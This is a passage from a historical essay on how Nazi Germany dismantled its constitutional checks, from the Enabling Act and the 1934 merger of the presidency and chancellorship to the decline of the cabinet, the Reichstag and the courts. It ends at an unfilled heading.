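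Hitler agreed to nearly everything in conversation. He said that he would not go against the president, that judges would keep their security of office and that the states would survive. He also said he would declare a state of emergency and carry out his measures anyway if the Act failed. Kaas pointed out that only three people from the Centre had heard these assurances, and asked how the public would learn of them.

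The Centre wrote down its demands that evening. Morsey prints them beside the passages of Hitler's Reichstag speech of 23 March that came closest to meeting them. The Centre had asked for a denial of any threat to judicial independence, and Hitler said that judges who could not be removed must show "elasticity" in their verdicts. The Centre had asked for equality before the law for all who supported the state in its fight against subversion. Hitler offered it to those who did not refuse the government their support. His assurance about the churches was fuller, but he did not mention the committee.

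The deputies also expected a letter from Hitler confirming his promises. Brüning later remembered ministers assuring Kaas between the second and third readings that it had arrived. Schneider doubts the timing, since the second reading took about three minutes and the third about one. He thinks the ministers spoke to Kaas during the three-hour break after Hitler's speech. On 24 March a Centre deputy was still telling his colleagues that the letter was on its way, but it never came.

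Hitler told the cabinet that same morning that the committee would not be permanent. It would meet only when the government found that useful, would hear nothing about military matters and would have no influence on decisions. Hugenberg suggested a proper cross-party committee that included his own party, but Hitler said that it would soon try to extend its powers, and the ministers agreed with him. On 30 March an emergency decree removed every requirement in national law for the consent or advice of Reichstag committees.

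Kaas, writing anonymously in Centre newspapers on 5 April, said that the arrangement had only just begun and that he could not yet judge its worth. According to later accounts, the committee met three times, all that spring. The Centre dissolved itself in early July. The Act did not mention the committee, so its members had no enforceable right to information.

### Why the deputies agreed

The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff argues in *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) that each deputy's vote depended on what he expected the others to do. A deputy who refuses alone takes a great risk for nothing, but deputies who refuse together may succeed. If nobody signals that he will hold firm, everyone can take the general hesitation as a sign that the group will give in, and a trusted leader's statement may then decide the outcome. Ermakoff applies the same reasoning to the French parliament's vote of July 1940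 that handed power to Marshal Pétain. Historians usually explain the 1933 vote by saying that the deputies were afraid, that Hitler deceived them, or that they wanted what he wanted, but Ermakoff finds these kinds of explanation insufficient for both votes.

The Social Democrats are good evidence that fear alone does not explain the votes for the Act, since they were in more danger than the Centre and all 94 voted no. Their chairman, Otto Wels, spoke against the Act and pointed out that the government had won a majority and could rule within the constitution. Hitler replied that he was asking the Reichstag for something he could have taken anyway.

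The Centre's records fit Ermakoff's account only in part. Kaas told his deputies that refusal would have unpleasant consequences, that the president had accepted the Act and that the government would get its way regardless. Brüning called the Act the most monstrous thing anyone had ever demanded of a parliament, and warned that nothing guaranteed Hitler's promises. In a trial vote during the break, according to a deputy's note that Morsey cites, 57 deputies voted in favour, 9 voted against and 5 abstained. The 14 who had not voted in favour then voted yes with the rest for the sake of the party, which is the kind of alignment Ermakoff describes. But the other 57 had already voted yes in the trial vote, after hearing Brüning argue against the Act. Hitler's assurances and worry about Catholic officials and associations probably explain many of their votes.

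The five deputies of the liberal State Party told their supporters that the Centre's decision had made their votes unnecessary, but that they had decided as if the result depended on them. They said they had voted yes because they feared revolutionary violence across the country if the bill failed.

### Was the Act lawful?

In 1928 Carl Schmitt had argued that a two-thirds vote could amend the constitution but could not destroy its identity. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the standard commentary, and the jurist Richard Thoma disagreed. Like most lawyers, they read Article 76 as allowing changes of any kind, which made the content of the Act lawful. Schmitt himself welcomed the Act in 1933 as the victory of a "national revolution".

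The main objections concern procedure. The government had unlawfully excluded 81 elected deputies, and a French military court in Germany ruled in January 1947 that this made the Reichstag's composition illegal. Schneider concedes that the exclusion was unlawful, but he thinks lawyers in 1933 would have asked only whether enough members were present. He rejects the argument that threats made the votes void, because the Social Democrats had still been able to vote no. He also rejects the argument that Hitler's false promises made them void, because a deputy's motives do not affect the validity of his vote.

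Schneider raised an objection that earlier writers had missed, that the Act may not have validly passed the Reichsrat. The Reichsrat also had to approve constitutional amendments by two-thirds, and it let the Act through without debate on the evening of 23 March. In October 1932 the State Court had ruled that a national commissioner could not cast a state's votes there. Hindenburg's decree of 6 February 1933 still gave Papen control of Prussia's votes. Otto Braun's deposed ministers sued again the next day, and the case was still pending when the Reichsrat met. Papen controlled 13 votes, and another commissioner controlled Saxony's seven. Since 23 votes were enough to block the Act, it never had the majority it needed if three more were cast improperly. The government had sent commissioners to most of the other states as well, but Schneider lacked the records to settle the point. This is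 the strongest of the legal objections, because it relies on a judgment by the highest competent court.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice avoided the question of whether the Enabling Act was legal in 1952 by treating it as the product of a successful revolution. In 1933, the appearance of legality was enough to make officials obey. Arnold Brecht, who had spoken for Braun's government in the Reichsrat, believed that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup, but they saw no choice but to obey once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the Act.

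### What became of the limits

Hitler had told the Reichstag that the states would continue to exist. Eight days later a cabinet law reallocated the seats in the state parliaments to match the national election result. It also cancelled the Communists' seats in the Reichstag, which Göring had already stopped counting. A law of 7 April placed governors over the states. From then on the state governments, which instructed the members of the Reichsrat, followed orders from Berlin.

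The limit protected the Reichstag as an institution but not the parties in it. The interior ministry banned the Social Democrats on 22 June and cancelled their seats on 7 July, although their remaining deputies had voted for Hitler's foreign policy declaration in May. The other parties dissolved themselves under pressure. On 14 July the cabinet made the Nazi Party the only legal party. The jurist Ulrich Scheuner wrote that year that the cabinet could even take away the Reichstag's right to legislate without touching the "institution". Carl-Hermann Ule, a younger lawyer, tried to define what the cabinet could not do to the Reichstag, and later called the attempt futile.

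Hugenberg's resignation at the end of June tested the clause on "the present government". The act of October 1923 would have expired if the party composition of the cabinet had changed. Frick had considered tying the new Act to the cabinet's composition too, and the Centre had asked for the phrase to be clarified, but the final text referred only to the government's replacement "by another". Schmitt had already argued that the government was essentially its leader, and other jurists agreed that only the chancellor's resignation would end the Act. The Act therefore stayed in force after Hugenberg, who had spent two months helping to pass it, left the cabinet.

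On 30 January 1934 a Reichstag made up of Hitler's followers passed the law on the reconstruction of the Reich. It abolished the state parliaments, transferred the states' sovereign powers to the national government and allowed that government to make new constitutional law. The limits in Article 2 of the Enabling Act no longer bound the cabinet, which abolished the Reichsrat on 14 February. Schneider notes that the Reichsrat consented.

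In early 1934, the chancellor was still limited by the president's power to dismiss him and by the Act's 1937 expiry date, though the Reichstag later renewed the Act.

### What was visible by February 1934

The law gazette and the newspapers carried everything in this table.

| Date | What a reader could have noted | Check concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 1933 | A decree suspends seven basic rights with no end date | Revocation of decrees; elections |
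| 23 March 1933 | The Reichstag's rules count absent members as present, and its president leaves 81 members out of his total | Two-thirds rule |
| 23 March 1933 | Commissioners cast states' votes in the Reichsrat despite the State Court's ruling | Reichsrat; State Court |
| 24 March 1933 | The chancellor, and not the president, will sign the cabinet's laws | President's signature |
| 31 March 1933 | A cabinet law remakes the state parliaments eight days after Hitler's promise about the states | Independence of the states |
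| End of June 1933 | Hugenberg leaves the cabinet and the Act stays in force | Lapse of the Act |
| 14 July 1933 | Only one party is legal | Elections; confidence |
| End of 1933 | The cabinet has passed 218 laws, and the Reichstag none since the Enabling Act | Laws and budget |
| 30 January 1934 | The cabinet may make constitutional law | Two-thirds rule |
| 14 February 1934 | The cabinet abolishes the Reichsrat | Objection to laws |

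The national government had controlled the Reichsrat's votes for almost a year when the cabinet abolished it. The cabinet's decision to give the Centre's committee no influence remained secret. But Kaas had told the public that the committee existed, so a journalist could have asked him at any time that spring which draft laws it had seen.

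## How the offices of president and chancellor were merged, August 1934

By the spring of 1934, the president's power under Article 53 to dismiss the chancellor was the only lawful means of removing Hitler that could still work. The Reichstag could withdraw its confidence from him, and only it could accuse him before the State Court, but all its deputies came from a single list that the Nazis had drawn up. Voters had no other party to choose. The Enabling Act's expiry in 1937 would have ended his cabinet's power to make laws, but he would still have been chancellor.

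President Hindenburg had brought down one chancellor and abandoned two others in 1932 and 1933. To dismiss Hitler, he would have needed a successor willing to take the post and countersign the order, and soldiers willing to enforce it against the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force. He was also 86 and had been seriously ill since April. In early June he withdrew to Neudeck, his estate in East Prussia, where his son Oskar and Otto Meissner, who ran his office, had considerable influence over who could see him.

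### The threat of June 1934

Ernst Röhm, who led the SA, hoped to replace the professional army with a people's militia built from his own men. The generals distrusted him, and conservatives complained about SA violence. On 17 June Vice-Chancellor Papen criticised the regime in a speech at the University of Marburg. When Hitler visited Neudeck four days later, Hindenburg threatened to dismiss him and declare martial law unless he ended the tension at once. In the usual account, the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, delivered the threat.

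Between 30 June and 2 July, Hitler responded by having the SS and the police kill Röhm, other SA leaders and a number of people with no connection to the SA. The dead included Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, and two of Papen's closest aides. Papen was under house arrest. Hindenburg sent Hitler a telegram of thanks, and on 3 July the cabinet passed a law declaring the killings legal.

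Some historians think Hindenburg's threat finally made Hitler act, while the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's page *Law on the Head of State of the German Reich* describes a bargain in which army leaders promised Hitler their future support in exchange for the purge. Both explanations can be true, because Hindenburg's threat was credible only if the army would carry it out. Once Hitler had given the generals what they wanted, they had much less reason to help the president remove him.

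Hindenburg had used his power over Hitler and got what he asked for, but his position was weaker afterward. Schleicher, a former chancellor who might have led another government, was dead. Papen, who had persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler and might have tried to persuade him to dismiss Hitler, had lost his staff.

### The amendment that should have made Erwin Bumke acting president

Hitler knew by April that Hindenburg would probably die before the end of the year. The Nazis themselves had written the constitutional rule for what would happen next.

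Under the original Article 51, the chancellor stood in for the president if he died, until voters elected a new one. When Friedrich Ebert died in 1925, the chancellor did so for about two weeks, and then a special law gave the duties to the president of the supreme court. In December 1932 the Nazis proposed having the president of the supreme court stand in in all future cases. The Karlsruher Zeitung (1932) listed their bill among the motions waiting for the new Reichstag when it opened on 6 December. Wilhelm Frick moved the bill, according to Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, an index to the parliamentary record. The Reichstag held the final vote on 9 December, the day it adjourned.

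Time gave two reasons for the bill. Many Germans feared that if Hindenburg died, Schleicher, then chancellor, would become acting president and give way to the former crown prince, restoring the monarchy. Hindenburg had also reportedly told Hitler that he might appoint him chancellor, but only if Hindenburg's death would not then make Hitler president. *PRESIDENT OF REICH* (1932), a report from Berlin in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, described the same objection as something that was "understood". Neither report proves what Hindenburg said in private, and Time wrongly called the bill the first law since 1930. But the rule did remove the objection, and Hindenburg appointed Hitler seven weeks after the vote.

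Every party except the Communists and the German Nationalists supported the bill. The Social Democrats and the Centre saw it as a sensible precaution because it stopped any chancellor, including Hitler, from taking over a dead president's powers.

Erwin Bumke, a conservative judge, had been president of the supreme court since 1929. Without the merger, he would have become acting president on Hindenburg's death, with the power to dismiss Hitler, until Germany elected a new head of state. He probably would not have used that power, as he had become a paying supporter of the SS in July 1933. But Hitler would have had to rely on Bumke's restraint and then win or rig the election.

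### The law of 1 August 1934

At half past nine in the evening on 1 August, Hitler told his cabinet that the doctors gave Hindenburg at most 24 hours to live (Bundesarchiv, *Ministerbesprechung vom 1. August 1934, 21.30 Uhr*). Frick, now interior minister, presented a draft law on the head of state, which undid the arrangement he had proposed in the Reichstag twenty months earlier. The cabinet approved it.

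The law had two sections:

- **Section 1, first sentence.** The office of Reich President "will be combined with" that of Reich Chancellor. The cabinet did not abolish the presidency, so the president's powers continued to exist.
- **Section 1, second sentence.** The president's existing powers pass to "the Führer and Reich Chancellor Adolf Hitler". The draft attached to the minutes gives only the title, and someone added the name before publication. The change tied the powers to one man, which left it unclear what a later chancellor would inherit.
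- **Section 1, third sentence.** Hitler chooses his own deputy. USHMM's English version has "successor", but the German word is *Stellvertreter*, a stand-in.
- **Section 2.** The law takes effect at the moment of Hindenburg's death.

Offices merge when one person or group comes to hold, by law or in practice, posts that were meant to check one another. After the merger of August 1934, Hitler could sign an order as head of state and countersign it as head of government. He also took over the president's command of the armed forces and power to issue emergency decrees.

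The second section explains why the ministers hurried. Hindenburg died at nine the next morning, less than twelve hours after their meeting began. If they had waited for his death, Bumke would have become acting president and they would have had to take the powers away from him. Because they acted in advance, there was never a vacancy for Bumke to fill, and the 1932 amendment, which the law did not mention, had nothing to apply to.

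Hitler and fourteen ministers signed the law merging the offices. The economics minister, Kurt Schmitt, was ill and did not sign. Seven of the fifteen signatories, including Papen, Blomberg and the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, were conservatives or officials who had joined the cabinet in early 1933, when Papen and his allies expected such men to contain Hitler. Papen signed as vice-chancellor, although newspapers had reported four days earlier that he was leaving to become envoy in Vienna.

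The only disagreement recorded in the minutes was over who should sign the law. Hermann Göring proposed that the whole cabinet sign because the law was so important. Frick thought the full cabinet should sign only a proclamation on Hindenburg's death, but the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, backed Göring, and the others agreed. The minutes don't show anyone asking whether the cabinet had the authority to pass the law, but minutes of this kind leave things out, so a minister may have raised it. Meissner, whose job was to serve the president, also attended, and the minutes record no remark from him.

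Hitler declined the title of president, announcing that it belonged to Hindenburg forever and that people should call him Führer and Reich Chancellor. Nobody was Reich President again until 1945, when Hitler's will separated the offices again, making Karl Dönitz president and Joseph Goebbels chancellor.

The third sentence of Section 1 of the merger law covered Hitler's absence but not his death. On 13 December 1934 the cabinet filled the gap with another law, printed in the Bundesarchiv's *Ministerbesprechung vom 13. Dezember 1934, 16.15 Uhr*. It let Hitler name his successor in both offices until Germany had a new constitution. The ministers passed it unanimously, and the government never published it. Six days later Hitler named Göring and ordered him to have the ministers, the armed forces, the SA and the SS swear an oath to Göring personally as soon as Hitler died.

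### The oath

At the meeting on 1 August, Blomberg said he intended to have the soldiers swear an oath to Hitler as soon as Hindenburg died. They did so the next day. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jews Hard Hit by the Death of Hindenburg*, how the army would react if Hitler took over the presidency had been an open question until Blomberg answered it.

The republic's soldiers originally swore loyalty to the constitution. From December 1933 they swore to serve their people and fatherland. In the new oath, each man swore by God to offer "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler, the supreme commander, and to be ready to give his life for the oath (English translation in German History in Documents and Images, *The Reichswehr Swears an Oath of Allegiance to Adolf Hitler*).

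The soldiers' oath rested on Blomberg's order alone for eighteen days, until a law of 20 August prescribed it. That law also required civil servants, including judges, to swear loyalty and obedience to Hitler by name, though their oath still included a promise to observe the laws.

The oath mattered to anyone planning to remove Hitler, though an oath cannot make soldiers obey and the generals had already decided to support him. If Hindenburg had dismissed Hitler in the summer of 1933, soldiers could have followed the president without breaking their word. After 2 August 1934, an officer who moved against Hitler would be breaking an oath he had sworn before God, whatever the constitution said about chancellors.

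### The referendum of 19 August

Hitler told the cabinet that he wanted the people to confirm the law merging the offices, and Frick suggested holding the vote on 19 August. A cabinet law of July 1933 allowed the government to hold referendums on laws it had passed. The ballot paper carried the first section of the law and a question asking German men and women whether they approved of the arrangement. The law was already in force and had no provision for what would happen if voters rejected it.

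On the eve of the vote, Oskar von Hindenburg said on the radio that his father had seen Hitler as his direct successor. Yet the president had reportedly left Hitler a letter recommending a return to the monarchy. Papen had delivered the letter, but the government never published it, and nobody found it among the records captured in 1945. The army soon promoted Oskar to major general.

The official result was 38,394,848 votes in favour and 4,300,370 against, or 89.93 per cent yes, on a turnout of 95.65 per cent. Another 873,668 ballots were blank or invalid.

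Storm troopers stood at polling stations and marched clubs and societies there to vote. Some stations had no booths, and others had banners reading "only traitors enter here" to discourage people from voting in secret. Officials handed out ballot papers already marked yes and counted spoiled papers as approval. In some places they recorded more votes than there were voters.

The results still give some evidence of public opinion. *Die Volksabstimmung über das Staatsoberhaupt des Deutschen Reichs am 19. August 1934*, the official final count by district, gives 96.0 per cent yes in East Prussia but only 81.5 per cent in Berlin, where 226,216 people voted no. In Hamburg about a fifth of the votes were against. Berlin and Hamburg had been strongholds of the left, so the pattern is roughly what one would expect if many people voted as they wished. The national share of no votes had also doubled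 since the referendum of November 1933. Goebbels wrote in his diary that he had expected more yes votes.

Ian Kershaw, Hitler's biographer, concludes that even allowing for the manipulation, the great majority of Germans supported him. Victor Klemperer, a Dresden professor of Jewish descent who voted no, guessed in his diary that a third of the yes voters had acted out of fear, a third out of intoxication and a third out of both, but nobody can separate those groups now. The vote did not constrain Hitler, since he already had the powers of both offices and would have kept them if he had lost.

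### Was the merger lawful?

The case against the merger's legality begins with Article 2 of the Enabling Act, which guaranteed the president's rights. Historians have long read this guarantee as barring the cabinet from altering the presidency. The merger ended the presidency as a separate elected office. It also set aside the 1932 succession rule and Article 41 of the constitution, under which the people elected the president. Hindenburg did not sign the merger law.

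The legal defence of the merger relies on the law of 30 January 1934 on the reconstruction of the Reich. Article 4 of that law allowed the government to make new constitutional law, with no exception for the president, and Hindenburg himself signed it. Two weeks later the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat, which Article 2 of the Enabling Act had also protected, and no official body objected. On this view, Article 2 had stopped protecting the presidency six months before the cabinet merged the offices.

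An opponent could reply that a general power does not cancel a specific guarantee unless the law says so. This is a respectable legal argument, but the cabinet had already acted against it by abolishing the Reichsrat. A better objection is that a one-party Reichstag and a Reichsrat whose members took their instructions from Berlin had passed the January law. The law's preamble, in Tschentscher's translation (*Law About the Reconstruction of the Empire*), presents the vote of November 1933 as evidence that the German people had reached an "inseparable inner unity". Someone who accepts the January law has little left to say against the merger, but rejecting that law also means rejecting much of what the cabinet had done since.

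The referendum also gave Hitler's supporters a weak legal argument. Article 76 let voters amend the constitution by popular initiative if a majority of the electorate agreed, and officially 84 per cent of the electorate voted yes. But citizens had not initiated this vote, and any honest court would have rejected the result because voters were coerced.

### Who could have challenged it

No court ruled on any of this, because nobody brought a case. The possible plaintiffs were few:

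| Possible plaintiff | Route | Position in August 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Reichstag | Accuse the chancellor before the State Court | One party held every seat |
| A state | Sue the national government before the State Court, as Prussia did in 1932 | The states had lost their sovereign powers, and Göring, who headed Prussia's government, had signed the law |
| Bumke | Claim the acting presidency | He did not object |
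| A private citizen | Dispute the law's validity in an ordinary lawsuit | Possible in theory, but the police could detain the citizen without trial |

Bumke had the strongest personal claim, but pressing it would have been awkward. As president of the supreme court he also presided over the State Court, which had ruled on Prussia's case in 1932, so he would have been asking his own court to make him head of state.

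A private lawsuit would have had some legal basis, because the supreme court had held in 1925 that judges could refuse to apply a statute that conflicted with the constitution. A civil servant dismissed for refusing the oath might have argued that Hitler was not lawfully head of state, but the judges hearing the case would also have sworn obedience to him.

The Reich President was still responsible for enforcing the State Court's judgments, and Hitler now held the president's powers. Even a plaintiff who won a case against Hitler there would have had to rely on him to enforce the judgment.

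### What was visible in August 1934

| Date | What a reader could have noted | Check concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1934 | A cabinet law declares the killings legal, a former chancellor's among them | Courts; appointment and dismissal |
| 2 August 1934 | A law merging the two offices carries the previous day's date and no presidential signature | Appointment and dismissal; countersignature |
| 2 August 1934 | Soldiers swear obedience to Hitler by name before any statute provides for it | Command of the army |
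| After 2 August 1934 | Bumke does not take over as acting president, and nobody calls a presidential election | Succession; elections |
| 19 August 1934 | Voters are asked to approve a law already in force | Elections |

Newspapers printed doctors' bulletins on Hindenburg's decline, so readers could also have asked in advance who would succeed him. The constitution had specified this since December 1932. Readers could not have known about Hindenburg's threat, the letter about the monarchy or the secret law on Hitler's successor.

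### Who could remove a chancellor

Under the 1919 constitution, the Reichstag, by a simple majority, and the president could each remove a chancellor without the other's consent. From 1930 only the president could do so in practice, because he could dissolve a Reichstag that turned against his chancellor. From 2 August 1934 nobody could, because Article 53 still gave the president the power to dismiss the chancellor and Hitler now held the powers of both offices.

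## What the old institutions did after 1934

After August 1934 nobody in Germany could lawfully remove Hitler, but most of the institutions that had restrained chancellors stayed open. Ministers still signed laws, and judges still decided disputes over wages and rents.

### The Reichstag

After passing the Enabling Act, the Reichstag met 19 times and adopted seven laws, according to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*, a short history by today's German parliament. The government made 986 laws in the same period. One of the Reichstag's seven laws, passed in January 1934, let the cabinet write constitutional law. The Reichstag passed three more at the Nuremberg party rally on 15 September 1935: a flag law and two race laws that took full citizenship from Jews and forbade them to marry non-Jewish Germans. Two extended the Enabling Act. The last annexed the city of Danzig on 1 September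 1939, as German troops invaded Poland.

In December 1933 the Reichstag still appointed committees under Article 35 of the constitution, but it never convened them, and it appointed none after the elections of 1936 and 1938.

The deputies, who swore allegiance to Hitler, had good reason not to complain. A seat brought prestige and a comfortable income, and the party used seats to reward long-serving officials. Hugenberg, who had lost his ministries in 1933, kept his seat as a guest of the Nazi group until 1945.

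### The cabinet stops meeting

Historians usually count about 70 cabinet meetings in 1933, about 20 in 1934, 12 in 1935 and four in 1936. Hockerts's *Basislager der Forschung* (2005), an account of the published chancellery files, gives six for 1937 and one for 1938. The figures for laws come from a table that Morsey reprints, and its identical totals for 1936, 1937 and 1938 look rounded.

| Year | Cabinet meetings | Laws made by the government | Laws passed by the Reichstag |
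|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | about 70 | 218 (after the Enabling Act) | 0 (after the Enabling Act) |
| 1934 | about 20 | 190 | 1 |
| 1935 | 12 | 149 | 3 |
| 1936 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| 1937 | 6 | 100 | 1 |
| 1938 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1939 | 0 | 65 | 2 |
| 1940–1945 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

The government made 129 laws from 1939 onwards, although its members no longer met. According to Hartmannsgruber's *Spiegel einer Diktatur*, the chancellery sent each draft round the ministries, and the ministers settled their differences in writing. If they could not agree, Hitler decided or put the matter off. Even in 1933 the ministers had hardly used their meetings to argue and decide together, so the majority vote in Article 58 had fallen out of use well before the meetings stopped.

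The last cabinet meeting took place on 5 February 1938, the day after Hitler took direct command of the armed forces. He promised the ministers another meeting several times but never held one. Hartmannsgruber points out in *Der Weg in den Krieg* that the law gazette still named the "Reich government" as the body that had adopted each law. A reader of the gazette would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

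Hitler also set up new bodies that did little or nothing. On 4 February 1938 he created a Secret Cabinet Council to advise him on foreign policy, but it never met. A Ministerial Council for the Defence of the Reich, chaired by Göring, first met on the day Germany attacked Poland in 1939. It rushed through many prepared decrees and held its sixth and last meeting that November.

Hjalmar Schacht, a minister without a department, later testified that he had tried to stop the invasion of Poland. He said he had appealed to the army's commander-in-chief, arguing that Hitler's order broke the constitution because the cabinet had not authorised it. If his account is true, he invoked the cabinet's authority over war eighteen months after its last meeting, and the army ignored him.

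After the war, the prosecutors at Nuremberg asked the International Military Tribunal to declare the cabinet a criminal organisation. The judges refused because the group was small enough to try its members one by one, and because nobody had shown that it had really acted as a group after 1937. They found that by then it was "merely an aggregation of administrative officers" under Hitler's absolute control.

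### Lammers and the Reich Chancellery

With no cabinet meetings, the ministers relied on Hans Heinrich Lammers to circulate their drafts and get decisions from Hitler. Lammers was a career official who ran the Reich Chancellery and became a minister himself in 1937. Hitler disliked paperwork and gave his orders orally, so Lammers reported to him in person and wrote down the results. Editors found 552 subjects of such reports in the chancellery files for 1937 and about 400 for 1939. Hitler ruled on a new embassy in Washington, the colour of number plates and the names of streets in Munich. He could take any question that interested him away from a minister.

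Hitler increasingly used the *Führererlass*, or Führer decree, an order in his own name that had no required form. Unlike a law, it did not have to circulate among the ministries. In July 1939 he used a secret decree to partly reverse the pay cuts that civil servants had suffered in the Depression. The civil servants were not allowed to know about it and just found more money in their pay.

Lammers had no independent power. In August 1939 he had to ask Hitler's adjutants for an appointment, and he waited four weeks without getting one. His office never handled the SS, foreign policy or the conduct of the war. From 1943 he also had to compete with Martin Bormann, the head of the party's chancellery, who became Hitler's secretary that year.

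The ministries could still stop one another. Lammers's office blocked Bormann's proposal to let party staff apply for the forced retirement of officials they considered unreliable. The Prussian finance minister, Johannes Popitz, prevented the national government from taking over the universities.

The old institutions could not stop Hitler. In April 1937 he ordered the compulsory sterilisation of children born to German mothers and Black soldiers of the French occupation force. The Foreign Office warned that this would be illegal, since the children had no hereditary disease, and would cause an outcry abroad. It suggested interning the children in a labour camp and later deporting them instead. Lammers put the objection to Hitler in May. Hitler insisted, and doctors sterilised the children.

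### Renewing the Enabling Act

The Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937. That January, officials discussed whether it needed renewing, and Morsey prints their letters.

Franz Albrecht Medicus of the interior ministry thought the government no longer needed the Enabling Act to make laws. He reasoned that the law of January 1934 already let it make constitutional law, so it could certainly make ordinary law. He also held that the Führer was the supreme legislator and could issue any rule he liked. The only problem he found was technical, in that without the Act nothing would fix the date on which a government law took effect.

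Friedrich Wilhelm Kritzinger of the justice ministry agreed that the government needed no new authority. He thought it absurd for its power to still rest on the consent of the 1933 Reichstag, which had included Centre deputies and Democrats. He also saw a problem with asking the current Reichstag, because that would recognise it as superior to the government and to Hitler. He saw little sense in the government authorising itself either. He wrote that if anyone had to grant the power, it should be Hitler.

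Lammers thought a new law was necessary, and Hitler wanted the Reichstag to pass it. The interior ministry drafted a bill under which Hitler would issue the laws after the cabinet had discussed them, a more honest description of the system. But at the cabinet meeting of 26 January, Hitler now preferred to extend the old Act for psychological reasons, and especially because of opinion abroad. Four days later the Reichstag unanimously extended it until 1941.

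The second renewal took a single day, 30 January 1939. Lammers's office sent Hitler a note about the expiry date, and Hitler asked for an extension to May 1943. Kritzinger, who had moved to the chancellery, drafted it, and the Reichstag passed it.

For the third renewal of the Enabling Act, Hitler planned a Reichstag sitting on 30 January 1943, the tenth anniversary of his appointment, but cancelled it six days beforehand. The government extended the Reichstag's term to 1947 without asking it. In March Hans Ficker, an official in the chancellery, listed the options for the Act. He thought a Reichstag law would be best, even one passed late and backdated. Otherwise, he wrote, Hitler could issue a decree, or the government could let the Act lapse, since only a few lawyers still remembered that the government's laws depended on it.

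On 10 May 1943 Hitler chose to act by decree, ordering the government to go on using its powers under the Enabling Act and reserving the right to have the Reichstag confirm this later. German History in Documents and Images describes the decree as making the Act permanent. The decree's text did not go quite that far, but the Reichstag never met to confirm it.

In 1933 Hitler needed parliament's consent to make laws without it, but in 1943 he granted his government that power himself. In 1944 the jurist Gerhard Wacke wrote that the clause under which the Enabling Act would expire with "the present government", which the Centre Party had once tried to clarify, could now only raise a smile.

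### The dual state

The courts are harder to judge than the Reichstag or the cabinet because they kept doing real work. The best-known account of that work is *The Dual State*, published in the United States in 1941. Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer and Social Democrat, wrote much of it in secret in Berlin, where he practised until he fled in 1938.

Fraenkel argued that two systems of rule existed side by side. The normative state was the legal order of statutes, courts and contracts, including the laws the Nazis added. In the prerogative state, the Gestapo (the secret police) and the party used force as they saw fit, and their victims had no legal remedy. He traced the arrangement to the Reichstag Fire Decree, which he called the "constitutional charter" of the Third Reich.

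Officials of the prerogative state decided when ordinary law applied. As *Legal Theory and the Politics of Legal Space* (Dyzenhaus, 2021) summarises Fraenkel's argument, ordinary law governed a dispute only as long as those officials did not find it inconvenient. Fraenkel thought the regime tolerated ordinary law mainly because it had kept a capitalist economy, in which firms need to know that courts will enforce their contracts.

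One of Fraenkel's own cases helped him arrive at the idea. Douglas Morris, who has written a book on Fraenkel, describes it in the journal JUSTICE (2021). In 1933 the regime took over the German Freethinkers Alliance, a left-wing workers' association with a profitable cremation society. It ended the association's political activity but kept the business under a new name. Several dismissed employees, including Delatowsky, sued for severance pay under a 1932 collective agreement.

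The Supreme Labour Court heard the case in late July 1936. As Fraenkel came in, the opposing lawyer warned him in a whisper that the Gestapo was there. The Gestapo's lawyer argued that the state had eradicated the old association and created a new one, which owed the employees nothing. Fraenkel replied that the state could not create a private organisation out of nothing. The Gestapo's lawyer said the Gestapo could do with legal effect whatever it considered necessary. Fraenkel asked whether it could even dissolve a marriage, and the lawyer answered, "Without doubt!"

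The judges ruled for the employees the same day. They reasoned that the Gestapo could achieve its political aims without releasing the association from its contracts. The Gestapo then seized the association's assets, including the money owed to the employees, and paid it into the Prussian treasury.

The court still reasoned independently. It heard both sides and rejected the Gestapo's argument with the Gestapo in the room, but the employees did not get their money. Someone counting judgments against the Gestapo would have recorded a success for the courts, though checking whether the employees were paid would have shown that the judgment had no effect. Morris points out that the judges also learned from the result that next time they could either rule for the Gestapo at once or rule against it and look powerless.

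Franz Neumann, who had shared a law office with Fraenkel, rejected the theory in *Behemoth* (1942). He argued that Nazi Germany had no realm of law and was scarcely a state. The party, the army, the civil service and big business each ruled their own people and bargained with one another, and Hitler often issued orders ratifying the results. Thousands of predictable technical rules remained, but Neumann did not think predictability made them law, which to him meant general rules that independent judges applied equally to everyone.

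Fraenkel and Neumann agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about whether a rule that the police may set aside at any moment is still law. Fraenkel thought it could be, and Neumann thought it was not. Fraenkel's view is more useful for ordinary claims, such as a tenant's case against a landlord with no friends in the party, but Neumann's is closer to the truth for anyone the regime had singled out.

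In *The Remnants of the Rechtsstaat* (2018), Jens Meierhenrich largely agrees with Fraenkel. A *Rechtsstaat* is a state bound by law. Meierhenrich argues that parts of the old legal order survived and still mattered, and that calling the whole regime lawless hides how it worked. Fraenkel's work as a lawyer is evidence for this, since he could still represent opponents of the regime and sometimes win.

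Other evidence suggests that the surviving law often served the regime. In June 1936, a month before Fraenkel's hearing, the supreme court considered a contract that let the film company Ufa withdraw if illness, death or a similar cause kept the Jewish director Erik Charell from working. The judges held that being Jewish was a similar cause, without needing persuasion from a Gestapo lawyer. Nikolaus Wachsmann showed in *Hitler's Prisons* (2004) that ordinary prisons held more people than the concentration camps for most of the dictatorship.

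In 1940 Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, discovered that the authorities were killing disabled patients whose guardianship cases he oversaw. He forbade hospitals to hand them over and filed a murder complaint against the official in charge. The justice minister, Gürtner, showed him a letter in which Hitler had authorised the killings. Kreyssig answered that a letter could not make them lawful. Gürtner's ministry forced him to retire, but he survived, and the killings continued.

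The remaining law still protected some people, mostly against private opponents and minor officials, in matters that the police and the party did not care about. I know of no case in which it stopped Hitler from doing something he had decided to do.

### The resolution of April 1942

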